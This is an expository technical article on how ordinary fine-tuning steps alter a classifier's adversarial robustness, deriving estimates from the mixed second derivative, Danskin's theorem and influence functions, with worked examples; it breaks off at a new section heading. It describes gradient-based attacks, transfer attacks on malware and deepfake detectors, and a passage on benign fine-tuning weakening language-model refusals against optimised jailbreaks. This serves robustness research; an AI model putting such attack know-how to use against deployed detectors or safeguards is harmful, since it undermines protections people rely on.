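# How ordinary training steps change a model's adversarial robustness

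## What adversarial robustness is and what a training step changes

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep answering correctly when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the textbook case, in which an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. A person would not notice the pattern, but an image classifier that had recognised the panda now labels it a gibbon with high confidence.

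Developers update their models often, and each update can change adversarial robustness. Robustness and ordinary accuracy can move in opposite directions. An update that lowers the loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce) on harmless data can raise it on attacked data.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked this step by step in an image classifier that had already been trained on 14 million general photographs. They trained it further on Caltech-256, a collection of object pictures. Accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. The share of pictures the model still classified correctly under attack rose to about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Some of the early rise probably came from the model learning the task, since a picture it gets wrong without any attack can't count as robust.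 Task learning doesn't explain the later fall, because accuracy did not fall with it. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, had earlier seen something similar in networks without this second round of training. When training continued after the training loss had stopped falling, test accuracy could still improve, but robustness dropped sharply.

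### One loss, two gradients

Write the loss as $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, often millions of them), $x$ for the input and $y$ for the correct label. A trainer holds the data fixed and works out how $L$ would change if each parameter moved a little. This list of slopes is the parameter gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, and the trainer takes a small step against it:

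$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The step is benign if the data are harmless, the loss is ordinary, and the trainer does not intend to weaken the model.

An attacker holds the parameters fixed and computes the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which measures how $L$ changes when each input value moves a little. The attacker then moves the input along this gradient to increase $L$. Training uses the gradient of the same function, but with respect to the parameters. The ordinary training loss has no term for the size of the input gradient, so training can make that gradient much larger without any sign of this in the training curve.

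### How far the attacker may go

The alteration must be limited, because otherwise an attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. The attack radius, $\varepsilon$, is the largest alteration allowed, as measured by a norm (a rule for measuring size). Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may be at most $\varepsilon$. Researchers usually give $\ell_\infty$ radii in units of 1/255, which is one brightness level in a standard image file. Li and colleagues used 1/255, while 8/255 is a common choice for small images.

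The same radius allows very different changes in the two norms. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 has size 8/255 in the maximum norm but about 1.74 in the Euclidean norm. A robustness figure is therefore of little use without its radius and norm.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the radius. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) defines adversarial risk as the probability that any misclassified point exists within the radius around an input, and robustness as one minus that risk. Nobody can check every point, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, and a better attack can only lower it.

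The adversarial gap is the loss on the attacked input minus the loss on the clean one:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y)$$

For a small radius, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that the gap is roughly $\varepsilon$ times the size of the input gradient. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, this size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because the attacker can push each pixel in whichever direction raises the loss. Thousands of tiny effects then add up, whereas the effects of random noise would mostly cancel. In their experiments, this approximation closely predicted the measured damage.

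### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to look for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the main test for image classifiers. (The attacker climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of it.) It goes like this:

1. Start from the clean input, usually with a small random change inside the radius.
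2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every input value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value has now moved further than $\varepsilon$ from the original, pull it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the result if the model gets it wrong.

Li and colleagues ran 15 rounds with $\alpha$ at a quarter of the radius, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other and most of the way back. The fast gradient sign method needs less compute because it takes only one step, of size $\varepsilon$.

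To check how well the search works, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were tightly bunched, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. These results are decent evidence that the search works well on the models they tried, but they can't rule out rare points with much higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

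The same procedure also gives a defence. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks each training input anew at every step and then updates the parameters on the attacked version. The model thus learns to keep its worst-case loss low:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Training for robustness works, but it lowers ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at a radius of 4/255. Their robust accuracy ranges from 26% to 64%. Their clean accuracy ranges from 50% to 84%, compared with a reference of 93.58% for ordinary models.

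Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on new, usually narrower data. The developer may update all the parameters, only the last layer, or a small set of added parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning of an adversarially trained model can reduce its robustness. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), researchers removed parts of an adversarially trained image classifier and then fine-tuned the rest on clean data. Compared with the same models before fine-tuning, robustness deteriorated much faster than accuracy.

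### A worked example

A first derivative is a slope, and a second derivative is the rate at which a slope changes. The second derivative that matters most here is the mixed one, which is the rate at which the slope of the loss with respect to the input changes as a parameter changes.

A toy model with one parameter $\theta$ and one input number $x$ outputs $\theta x$. A positive output is correct, and the loss is $1 - \theta x$. As long as the output stays below 1, this is the hinge loss, a standard loss for classifiers. Let $x = 0.1$ and $\theta = 1$. The slope of the loss with respect to the parameter is $-x = -0.1$, so a benign step with learning rate 2 moves $\theta$ to 1.2. The slope with respect to the input is $-\theta$, so the step changes it from $-1$ to $-1.2$.

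| | Before the step ($\theta = 1$) | After the step ($\theta = 1.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Loss under attack, radius 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Adversarial gap, radius 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Loss under attack, radius 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| Adversarial gap, radius 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The step lowered the clean loss, as intended, but it also made the model rely more on an input so weak that an attacker with radius 0.3 can reverse its sign, so the loss under that attack rose. Li and colleagues suspect a similar cause in real fine-tuning, where the model gains accuracy from features that predict the label but that a small alteration can overturn.

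Two details of the table also apply to real networks. First, a wider gap between clean and attacked loss doesn't by itself mean a higher loss under attack. Against the weaker attacker, the gap widened but the attacked loss fell, because the clean loss fell by more than the gap grew. Second, loss under attack can change while robust accuracy stays the same. The model gets the input right at radius 0.05 and wrong at radius 0.3, both before and after the step. An evaluator should therefore say whether loss or accuracy changed.

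### Three questions about an update

People who ask whether an updated model is "still robust" may be asking any of three questions, which can have different answers for the same update: does an old adversarial example still fool the model, has the model as a whole become easier to attack, and have particular inputs lost protection?

A stored adversarial example is one that somebody made against an earlier version of a model and kept for re-testing, while a fresh attack is optimised against the updated model. The two can have very different success rates. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that attackers who could change 10 bytes of a malicious file evaded a detector 90% of the time when they worked directly against it. When they prepared the files on one model and tried them on another that differed in its random seed, they succeeded 35% of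 the time. Both models come from the same recipe, so there is no reason to think that a fresh attack would succeed less often against the second than against the first. But a developer who replaced the first with the second and re-ran the old files might conclude that security had improved a great deal.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, found the same trap on a larger scale, with 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces. Adversarial images made on one detector fooled another 7% of the time on average with one attack method and 20% with another. When the attacker could use the best source and method for each image, the rate was 64%, even without sources that shared the target's architecture or its full set of manipulated training images. Low transfer is weak evidence of robustness. (Both studies compare separately trained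 models. A short fine-tuning run leaves a model much closer to its old self, so I would be wrong to read these rates as forecasts for it; more stored examples should survive.)

A change in robust accuracy shows whether the model as a whole became easier to attack. Measuring that change requires running new attacks on both versions of the model, with the same radius, norm and effort.

A model can become more robust on average while some inputs lose protection. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, count "robustness negative flips", which are inputs for which no attack succeeded against the old model but at least one succeeds against the new one. They compared seven published robust classifiers, looking at every case where a more robust model replaced a less robust one, and found that roughly 2% to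 6% of test inputs lost protection. In one replacement, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 6.30% of inputs went from safe to vulnerable. About 7.2% must have gone the other way, so the outcome changed for about 13.5% of the test set even though the error rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### What "second-order" refers to

The literature uses "second-order" for several different things, and mixing them up leads to real mistakes.

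The mixed second derivative, $M$, also called the cross Hessian, gives the change in the input gradient for any small parameter change. In the toy model, $M$ is the single number $-1$. In a real network, it is a matrix with one row per input value and one column per parameter. $M$ is the basis for estimating how one training step changes the adversarial gap.

It can refer to the parameter Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the parameters alone. Larger eigenvalues mean that the loss surface curves more sharply as the parameters move. Xu and Zhang use a matrix of this kind, computed from the loss under attack, to study why adversarial training goes wrong late in a run. In the toy model, the gap grew even though the second derivative with respect to $\theta$ is exactly zero, so the loss surface has no curvature in $\theta$.

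It can also refer to terms that grow with the square of the step size or of training time. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use it this way for language models in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They prove that, under certain conditions, even if fine-tuning at first avoids the parameter directions that matter for safe behaviour, it still drifts into them, by a distance that grows with the square of training time. They find those directions with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a model's output distribution changes when its parameters move in each direction.

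Although $M$ is a second derivative, the effect that runs through it is proportional to the step size, not the step size squared, so it is of the same order as the improvement in the clean loss. In the toy example, halving the learning rate halves the growth of the gap at radius 0.3, from 0.06 to 0.03.

### Refusals are a related property

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and benign fine-tuning can weaken those refusals. This problem is related to the loss of adversarial robustness but distinct from it, because a model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request may still comply when somebody has optimised the input to get past the refusal. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) pointed out early that a model can behave well with ordinary users and still fail on worst-case inputs. The theory of Springer and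 colleagues concerns ordinary use. They measure how likely the model is to give good responses on a fixed distribution of prompts, with no attacker searching for prompts that make it fail.

For both cases, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the model fails. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless instructions. The average success rate of three optimised attacks rose from 18.8% to 20.4%, while the model's general ability barely changed. That increase is small, and it doesn't show how often the model would comply with the same requests asked directly, which has to be tested separately.

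Language models also lack a natural attack radius. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything, and that another language model often has to judge whether the attack worked. They regard robustness to small alterations as largely unsolved even for images, where the rules are clear. With text, two success rates are comparable only if they were measured with the same requests, attack and judge.

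## Estimating the effect of one step from the mixed second derivative

Before taking a training step, a developer can estimate how much it will change the adversarial gap. The estimate needs only the planned step, the test input and derivatives of the loss at the current parameters. Most of the derivation is straightforward calculus. The literature provides the theorem on how the attacker's best move changes with a step, how much computation the derivatives require, and some related formulas for full retraining.

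### One step, line by line

Let the step be $\theta' = \theta - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the ordinary training loss on some batch. The batch need not contain $x$, the test input whose robustness we are studying. We omit the label from the formulas because it stays fixed.

Take one particular alteration $\delta$, chosen before the step and kept afterwards. Expanding the loss at the attacked input around the old parameters gives

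$$L(\theta', x+\delta) = L(\theta, x+\delta) - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta)\cdot g + O(\eta^2)$$

If the training batch and the attacked input pull the parameters in similar directions, the dot product is positive and the attacked loss falls. (The parameter Hessian, whose link to robustness needs separate treatment, enters only in the $\eta^2$ remainder.) The same expansion holds at the clean input. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in the gap for this $\delta$:

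$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = -\eta\,\big[\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta) - \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x)\big]\cdot g + O(\eta^2)$$

So far, $\delta$ can have any size, and the expression contains no second derivative. Anyone who already has a specific attack can use the expression as it is, because the bracket contains two ordinary parameter gradients.

The mixed second derivative appears when $\delta$ is small. Its entries are $M_{ij} = \partial^2 L / \partial x_i \partial \theta_j$, and the bracket is then approximately $M^\top \delta$, so

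$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} \approx -\eta\, \delta^\top M g$$

The vector $Mg$ is the rate at which the input gradient changes as the parameters move along $g$. The step changes the parameters by $-\eta g$, so the input gradient changes by $-\eta Mg$. The product of this change with $\delta$ is the extra loss that the attack causes as a result of the step.

For the worst small $\ell_2$ attack, the gap is about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$, and the best alteration points along the unit input gradient $u = \nabla_x L / \|\nabla_x L\|_2$. When a vector changes slightly, its length changes by the component of that change along the vector. This gives

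$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} \approx -\eta\,\varepsilon\, u^\top M g$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the vector of signs of the input gradient replaces $u$, provided that no entry of the gradient is zero. Xu and Zhang derive the parameter gradient of the attacked loss in both norms, and it contains $M^\top u$ for $\ell_2$ and $M^\top$ times the sign vector for $\ell_\infty$. Multiplying their expression by $-\eta g$ estimates the effect of one training step, but they were studying adversarial training and had no reason to include this calculation.

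If the trainer uses momentum, weight decay or an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, the step is no longer $-\eta g$. The formulas still hold if the actual parameter change replaces $-\eta g$.

### Why robustness can go either way

Adding the change in the clean loss to the change in the gap gives the change in the loss under the worst small attack:

$$-\eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x)\cdot g + \varepsilon\, u^\top M g\big)$$

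An ordinary step on relevant data usually makes the first term in the brackets positive, which is the point of training. Nothing in ordinary training controls the sign of the second. If $u^\top M g$ is positive, the step shrinks the input gradient and the gap narrows. If it is negative, the gap widens, and the attacked loss rises once the radius passes

$$\varepsilon^* \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x)\cdot g}{-u^\top M g}$$

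In the toy model of the previous section, the numerator is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and the denominator is 0.1, so the crossover is at radius 0.1, between the two radii in the earlier table.

Both terms are proportional to $\eta$, as in the toy model, because the parameter change $\eta g$ enters only to the first power. The other derivative in $M$ is with respect to $\delta$. A smaller learning rate therefore shrinks the damage and the benefit by the same factor.

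The sign of the effect is known when adversarial training has reached a smooth minimum of the average attacked loss, which is the average clean loss plus the average gap. The gradients of these two parts cancel there, so if the clean loss has gradient $g$, the gap has gradient $-g$. To first order, a full-batch benign step on the same data then lowers the clean loss by $\eta\|g\|^2$ and widens the gap by the same amount. The attacked loss is unchanged at first order, and higher-order terms can only raise it because it started at a minimum. Real training never quite reaches such a minimum, and fine-tuning on new data has a different $g$, but the result is still a good reason to expect that ordinary training after adversarial training will start to undo it.

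### The two parts of M in logistic regression

Logistic regression is simple enough to write $M$ out in full. The model has weights $w$, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the margin is $m = y\,w^\top x$. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger one means more confidence. The loss is $L = \log(1+e^{-m})$. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the two gradients are

$$\nabla_w L = -y\,\sigma(-m)\,x, \qquad \nabla_x L = -y\,\sigma(-m)\,w$$

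To get $M$, differentiate the input gradient by $w$. The weights appear in it twice, once openly and once inside $\sigma(-m)$. The open $w$ contributes $-y\,\sigma(-m)\,I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For the hidden one, the derivative of $\sigma(-m)$ by $w$ is $-\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)\,y\,x$. Multiplying by $-y\,w$ and using $y^2 = 1$ gives the rest:

$$M = -y\,\sigma(-m)\,I + \sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,w x^\top$$

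The identity term is the direct effect of changing the weights. An input feature affects the loss in proportion to its weight, so a step that enlarges a weight makes that feature more useful to the attacker. The $wx^\top$ term reflects saturating confidence, since the loss curve flattens as the margin grows and every entry of the input gradient shrinks by the same factor.

For a step on the example itself, the two effects combine into a short expression for the change in the length of the input gradient:

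$$\Delta\|\nabla_x L\|_2 \approx \eta\,\sigma(-m)^2\left[\frac{m}{\|w\|_2} - \sigma(m)\,\|x\|_2^2\,\|w\|_2\right]$$

The gap widens when the weights are small and already point roughly the right way, because the first term in the brackets outweighs saturation, and it narrows when the weights are large and saturation outweighs that term. Narrowing the gap through saturation does not protect against wrong answers, since multiplying all the weights by ten would change the losses a great deal but leave every decision the same, on both clean and attacked inputs.

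Xu and Zhang give the general version of this split for a model with output $f$:

$$M = L''(f)\,\nabla_x f\,(\nabla_\theta f)^\top + L'(f)\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta f$$

(They write the transpose.) They use it to explain why adversarial training goes wrong late in a run, dropping the $L'$ term because $L'$ goes to zero as the model fits the data. That reason isn't enough for the logistic loss, because $L''$ goes to zero just as fast. The ratio $|L''|/|L'|$ is $\sigma(m)$, which tends to 1. The $L''$ term can still dominate, but only if the gradients of $f$ are large compared with the mixed derivative of $f$.

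### A worked example

Suppose an input has one strong feature equal to the label $y$ and 100 weak features each equal to $0.1y$. The model starts with $w = (2, 0, \ldots, 0)$, so it uses only the strong feature. It then takes one benign step on this example with $y = 1$ and $\eta = 1$.

The margin is 2 and $\sigma(-2) = 0.1192$, so the step adds $0.1192\,x$ to the weights. The strong weight becomes 2.1192 and each weak weight becomes 0.0119. The squared length of $x$ is $1 + 100 \times 0.01 = 2$, so the clean margin rises by 0.238.

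An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can lower the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The step raises that sum from 2 to 3.311, because 100 tiny weights add up to 1.192. At radius 0.2, the attacker could remove 0.4 from the margin before the step and can remove 0.662 after it.

| Input | Margin before | Margin after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.000 | 2.238 | 0.127 | 0.101 |
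| Stored attack on the strong feature only, radius 0.2 | 1.600 | 1.815 | 0.184 | 0.151 |
| Fresh $\ell_\infty$ attack, radius 0.2 | 1.600 | 1.576 | 0.184 | 0.188 |
| Fresh $\ell_\infty$ attack, radius 0.1 | 1.800 | 1.907 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Fresh $\ell_2$ attack, radius 0.2 | 1.600 | 1.814 | 0.184 | 0.151 |

The step makes the model more confident on the clean input and more robust at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.1, but less robust at radius 0.2. The worst-case $\ell_\infty$ margin changes by $0.1192 \times (2 - 11\varepsilon)$, where 11 is the sum of the absolute feature values, so the step starts to reduce robustness at $\varepsilon = 2/11$, or about 0.18. With more weak features of the same strength, this crossover would move down towards 0.1, the radius at which the attacker can erase a weak feature completely.

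As in the toy model, the gap in the loss grows at both $\ell_\infty$ radii, from 0.057 to 0.087 at radius 0.2 and from 0.026 to 0.037 at radius 0.1.

Both parts of $M$ are visible in the input gradient. The strong feature's entry shrinks in absolute value from 0.238 to 0.204, because saturation outweighs the growth of its weight. The weak features' entries go from zero to about 0.0011 each, or 0.115 in total. The sum of absolute values therefore rises from 0.238 to 0.319.

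None of these attacks succeeds, so robust accuracy at these radii stays the same. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that flips the answer, which is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, falls from 1.0 to 0.68. This is a much larger drop than one would expect from the margins at radius 0.2.

In this example, the small-radius formula overestimates the crossover, at about 0.27 instead of 0.18, even with the weak features' new entries counted correctly. The formula treats the loss as linear in the input, but the logistic loss curves upwards as an attacker pushes the margin down. The version with two parameter gradients doesn't have this error.

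### When the attacker's response can be ignored

In the table, the step weakens the stored attack and strengthens the fresh one. A real attacker would re-optimise, so the estimate must account for how the best attack changes with the parameters.

One direction is easy. An attacker who faces the new model can always reuse the old alteration, so the loss under the best new attack is at least the loss under the stored one. An estimate from a fixed attack is therefore a lower bound on the new worst-case loss, up to terms in $\eta^2$. (How stored examples behave in real tests is a matter for a later section.)

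Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, says when this bound is also the right answer at first order. Mądry and colleagues state it for adversarial training. Write the worst-case loss as $\phi(\theta) = \max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta)$, with $\delta$ ranging over a closed and bounded set. Suppose $L$ is differentiable in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, and its gradient is continuous in both. Then for a small move in direction $h$, the rate of change of $\phi$ is

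$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta)$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all best attacks on the current model. If there is only one best attack $\delta^*$, then $\phi$ is differentiable and its gradient is simply $\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*)$. The developer can freeze the attack and differentiate as though it were ordinary data.

Intuitively, a small step moves a unique best attack only slightly, and near its maximum the loss is almost flat in the directions still open to the attacker. In the $\ell_2$ row of the table, all the weight is on the strong feature before the step, so the only best attack lowers that feature by 0.2. After the step, the margin is 1.8146 under this stored attack and 1.8139 under a fresh one. Re-optimising the attack therefore lowers the margin by 0.0007, and halving the learning rate reduces this difference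 to about a quarter of its size.

Under $\ell_\infty$ the same starting point has infinitely many best attacks, because the weak features have zero weight and altering them within the radius does not affect the loss. By the theorem, the predicted change in the loss is the maximum over all these attacks. The prediction is $-0.036$ for the attack on the strong feature alone and $+0.004$ for the attack that also lowers every weak feature by 0.2. The second value is the maximum, and it matches the rise in the table. A developer who kept the first attack fixed would have predicted a fall in the loss instead of a rise. A smaller learning rate would not have helped, because the gain from re-optimising the attack is proportional to $\eta$ here.

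*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives when the theorem fails for linear models under $\ell_2$ attack. The attack reduces to choosing one number, the signed amount by which to shift the model's output. The worst-case loss is not differentiable when two values of this number both maximize the loss but give different parameter gradients. The theorem also fails when all the weights are zero. In least-squares regression, such a tie occurs when the model predicts the target exactly, because shifting the output up or down by the same amount then increases the loss equally.

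Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any one best attack lowers the worst-case loss. They showed that moving along this gradient raises the loss and inferred that moving the opposite way lowers it. The inference fails because the theorem's derivative is one-sided. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, gives a counterexample. The maximum of $\theta\delta$ over $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1 is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every $\delta$ is a best attack. Picking $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1, but a step in the negative direction raises $|\theta|$ because any step away from zero does.

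Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, published the refutation and showed that the failure can occur at every learning rate. The worked example also shows this failure: one step of adversarial training on the attack that lowers only the strong feature reduces the worst-case margin from 1.60 to 1.54. A step on another attack, which is equally effective before the step but also sets every weak feature to zero, raises the margin to 1.71. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the problem to relying on a single adversarial example, since a step that makes the model less sensitive to one may make it more sensitive to others.

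It is less clear how much this matters in deep networks. Latorre and colleagues built a training method that combines many best attacks to find a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their method raised robustness faster early in training and made the runs more stable. But the ordinary method still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, both very common, and the theory doesn't explain why. Cevher, a co-author of the paper, says the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice.

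For judging a benign step, near-ties between attacks are probably a bigger problem than exact ties. If two attacks do almost equally well, a modest step can change which one is best, and an estimate based on the previously best attack then misses the change. Mądry and colleagues found tightly bunched losses over 100,000 restarts, which suggests that near-ties are common. Keeping several good attacks and taking the largest predicted loss among them helps only if they include the one that is best after the step. In the worked example, random starting points would leave some weak features shifted up and others down, and would practically never line up all 100, so only an attack on the updated model finds that weakness reliably.

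The theorem also assumes that the attacker solves the maximisation exactly, which projected gradient descent does not do. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, but that adversarial training still works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) says that an attack far from optimal can give a misleading parameter gradient. Mądry and colleagues answer, correctly, that a local maximum is a true maximum over some smaller region. The theorem therefore holds for an attacker confined to that region, but this protects only against that attacker.

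### Computing the product without the matrix

$M$ is far too large to store. For an image with 3,072 values and a network with 10 million parameters, it has about 31 billion entries, which take up some 123 gigabytes for a single example. The estimate needs only the number $u^\top M g$, and differentiating twice gives it directly:

1. Compute the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, and have the software keep the record of how it did so.
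2. Form the single number $u \cdot \nabla_x L$, treating $u$ as a constant.
3. Differentiate that number by the parameters. The result is $M^\top u$, a vector with one entry per parameter.
4. Take its dot product with $g$.

$M^\top u$ doesn't depend on the planned step, so a developer can compute it once and then compare many candidate updates with one dot product each. Differentiating the dot product $\nabla_\theta L \cdot g$ with respect to the input gives $Mg$ instead, which is better for comparing many attacks on one input.

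The procedure is usually called double backpropagation. In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) counts the linear operations it needs (the matrix products or convolutions that take up most of the running time). For a network of $K$ layers, ordinary backpropagation needs $2K-1$ of them and double backpropagation needs $4K-1$. With 50 layers, double backpropagation needs 199 operations instead of 99, which is about twice the computation of an ordinary gradient.

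A finite difference avoids second derivatives altogether:

$$Mg \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta + hg, x) - \nabla_x L(\theta - hg, x)}{2h}$$

The finite-difference estimate requires two input gradients and works with any software that can compute them. It becomes inaccurate if $h$ is too large, because of the curvature of the loss, or too small, because of rounding error. The developer can try several values of $h$ and look for a range where the result is stable. Alternatively, the developer can compare the size of the input gradient at $\theta$ with its size at $\theta - \eta g$, which measures the change instead of extrapolating it. In the worked example, this comparison would have detected the weak features, which a naive sign vector misses because most software returns zero as the sign of zero.

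In networks with ReLU units, $M$ can miss part of a step's effect. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps when the input crosses zero. Etmann shows that, before the final loss, the network's input derivatives are locally constant in the biases (the constants added before each unit) and jump at certain thresholds. $M$ leaves out these jumps, but averaged over a dataset they can add up to an effect proportional to the step size. For example, if a unit outputs $\max(0, wx - b)$, raising $b$ a little leaves the slope unchanged for almost every input, but the few inputs near the threshold drop from slope $w$ to slope 0, and their number grows in proportion to the change in $b$. Etmann finds that averaging over a batch smooths the jumps enough for training to work, but an average of $M$-based estimates still leaves them out. The version with two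 parameter gradients is safer here because the loss itself has no jumps.

Developers should test any implementation against a real step. The developer copies the model, switches off random components such as dropout, holds the attack fixed, takes the step and compares the measured change in the loss with the prediction. A learning rate ten times smaller should cut the error by about a factor of 100, because the remainder is of order $\eta^2$. For the stored attack in the worked example, the prediction at $\eta = 1$ is $-0.0360$ and the true change is $-0.0330$, an error of 0.0031. At $\eta = 0.1$ the error is 0.00003. A merely tenfold drop would mean that the formula or the code contained a mistake, most likely a wrong sign or a transposed matrix.

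### Influence functions and full retraining

The one-step formula describes what happens immediately after an update. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, use closely related derivatives to estimate where training would end up if it ran to completion on slightly different data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into modern machine learning. If a trained model sits at the minimum of its average training loss, and the weight of one training example $z$ rises by a tiny amount, the minimum moves at the rate

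$$-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where $H$ is the parameter Hessian of the average training loss. The effect on the loss at an attacked test input follows from the chain rule:

$$-\nabla_\theta L(x+\delta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

This is the one-step formula with $H^{-1}$ in place of the learning rate. $H^{-1}$ stretches the movement along directions where the training loss is nearly flat and shrinks it along steep ones, so the same training example can widen the gap after one step and narrow it after full retraining, or the reverse.

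Koh and Liang also use the mixed derivative itself to estimate how the trained model would change if someone altered a training input by $\delta$. For $n$ training examples, the change is roughly $-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}M^\top\delta$, with $M$ taken at the altered training example. They use this estimate to construct attacks on the training set. In the one-step formula, $M$ is instead taken at the test input, and $\delta$ is the change an attacker makes to that input after training.

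The inverse Hessian makes influence functions require much more computation. Computing it directly takes operations that grow with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid this by approximating $H^{-1}$ times a vector through repeated Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as one gradient. On logistic regression for handwritten digits, their predictions closely matched actual retraining for the 500 most influential training examples. They also tested a small convolutional network. The theory assumes a strictly convex loss and a model at its exact minimum. Neither condition holds for a large network, so results on small models are weak evidence of how accurate the estimates would be for large ones.

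Deng, Dwork and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions*, ask how far the minimum would move if the developer switched from ordinary to adversarial training with a small radius. Leaving out a scale factor that comes from their way of measuring the radius, the answer for $\ell_2$ attacks is

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\Phi, \qquad \Phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i M_i^\top u_i$$

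$\Phi$ is the average over the training set of the vector $M^\top u$ that double backpropagation produces. $M^\top u$ is the parameter direction in which the input gradient grows fastest, and adversarial training pushes the parameters in the opposite direction. The formula requires every training example to have a nonzero input gradient, because $u$ is otherwise undefined.

From this shift, Deng and colleagues estimate that gaining robustness raises the clean loss by $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,\Phi^\top H^{-1}\Phi$. Direct calculation shows that the average gap falls by exactly twice that amount, so the shift always lowers the attacked loss when the radius is small enough. They checked the formula numerically using linear regression on 500 points in two dimensions, and its error shrank towards zero with the radius, as it should. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019) had already derived the same expression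 in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, where they also wrote it out for a network with one hidden layer and quadratic units.

For someone about to make a short update, the one-step formula takes less compute and is more directly relevant. Because $g$ is an average over the batch, each training example $z$ contributes $-\eta\,\delta^\top M\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$, divided by the batch size, to the change in the gap. A developer can therefore rank the examples in a harmless batch by how much each one would widen the gap on a chosen test input, and remove the worst of them before taking the step.

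## Whether parameter sharpness can stand in for robustness

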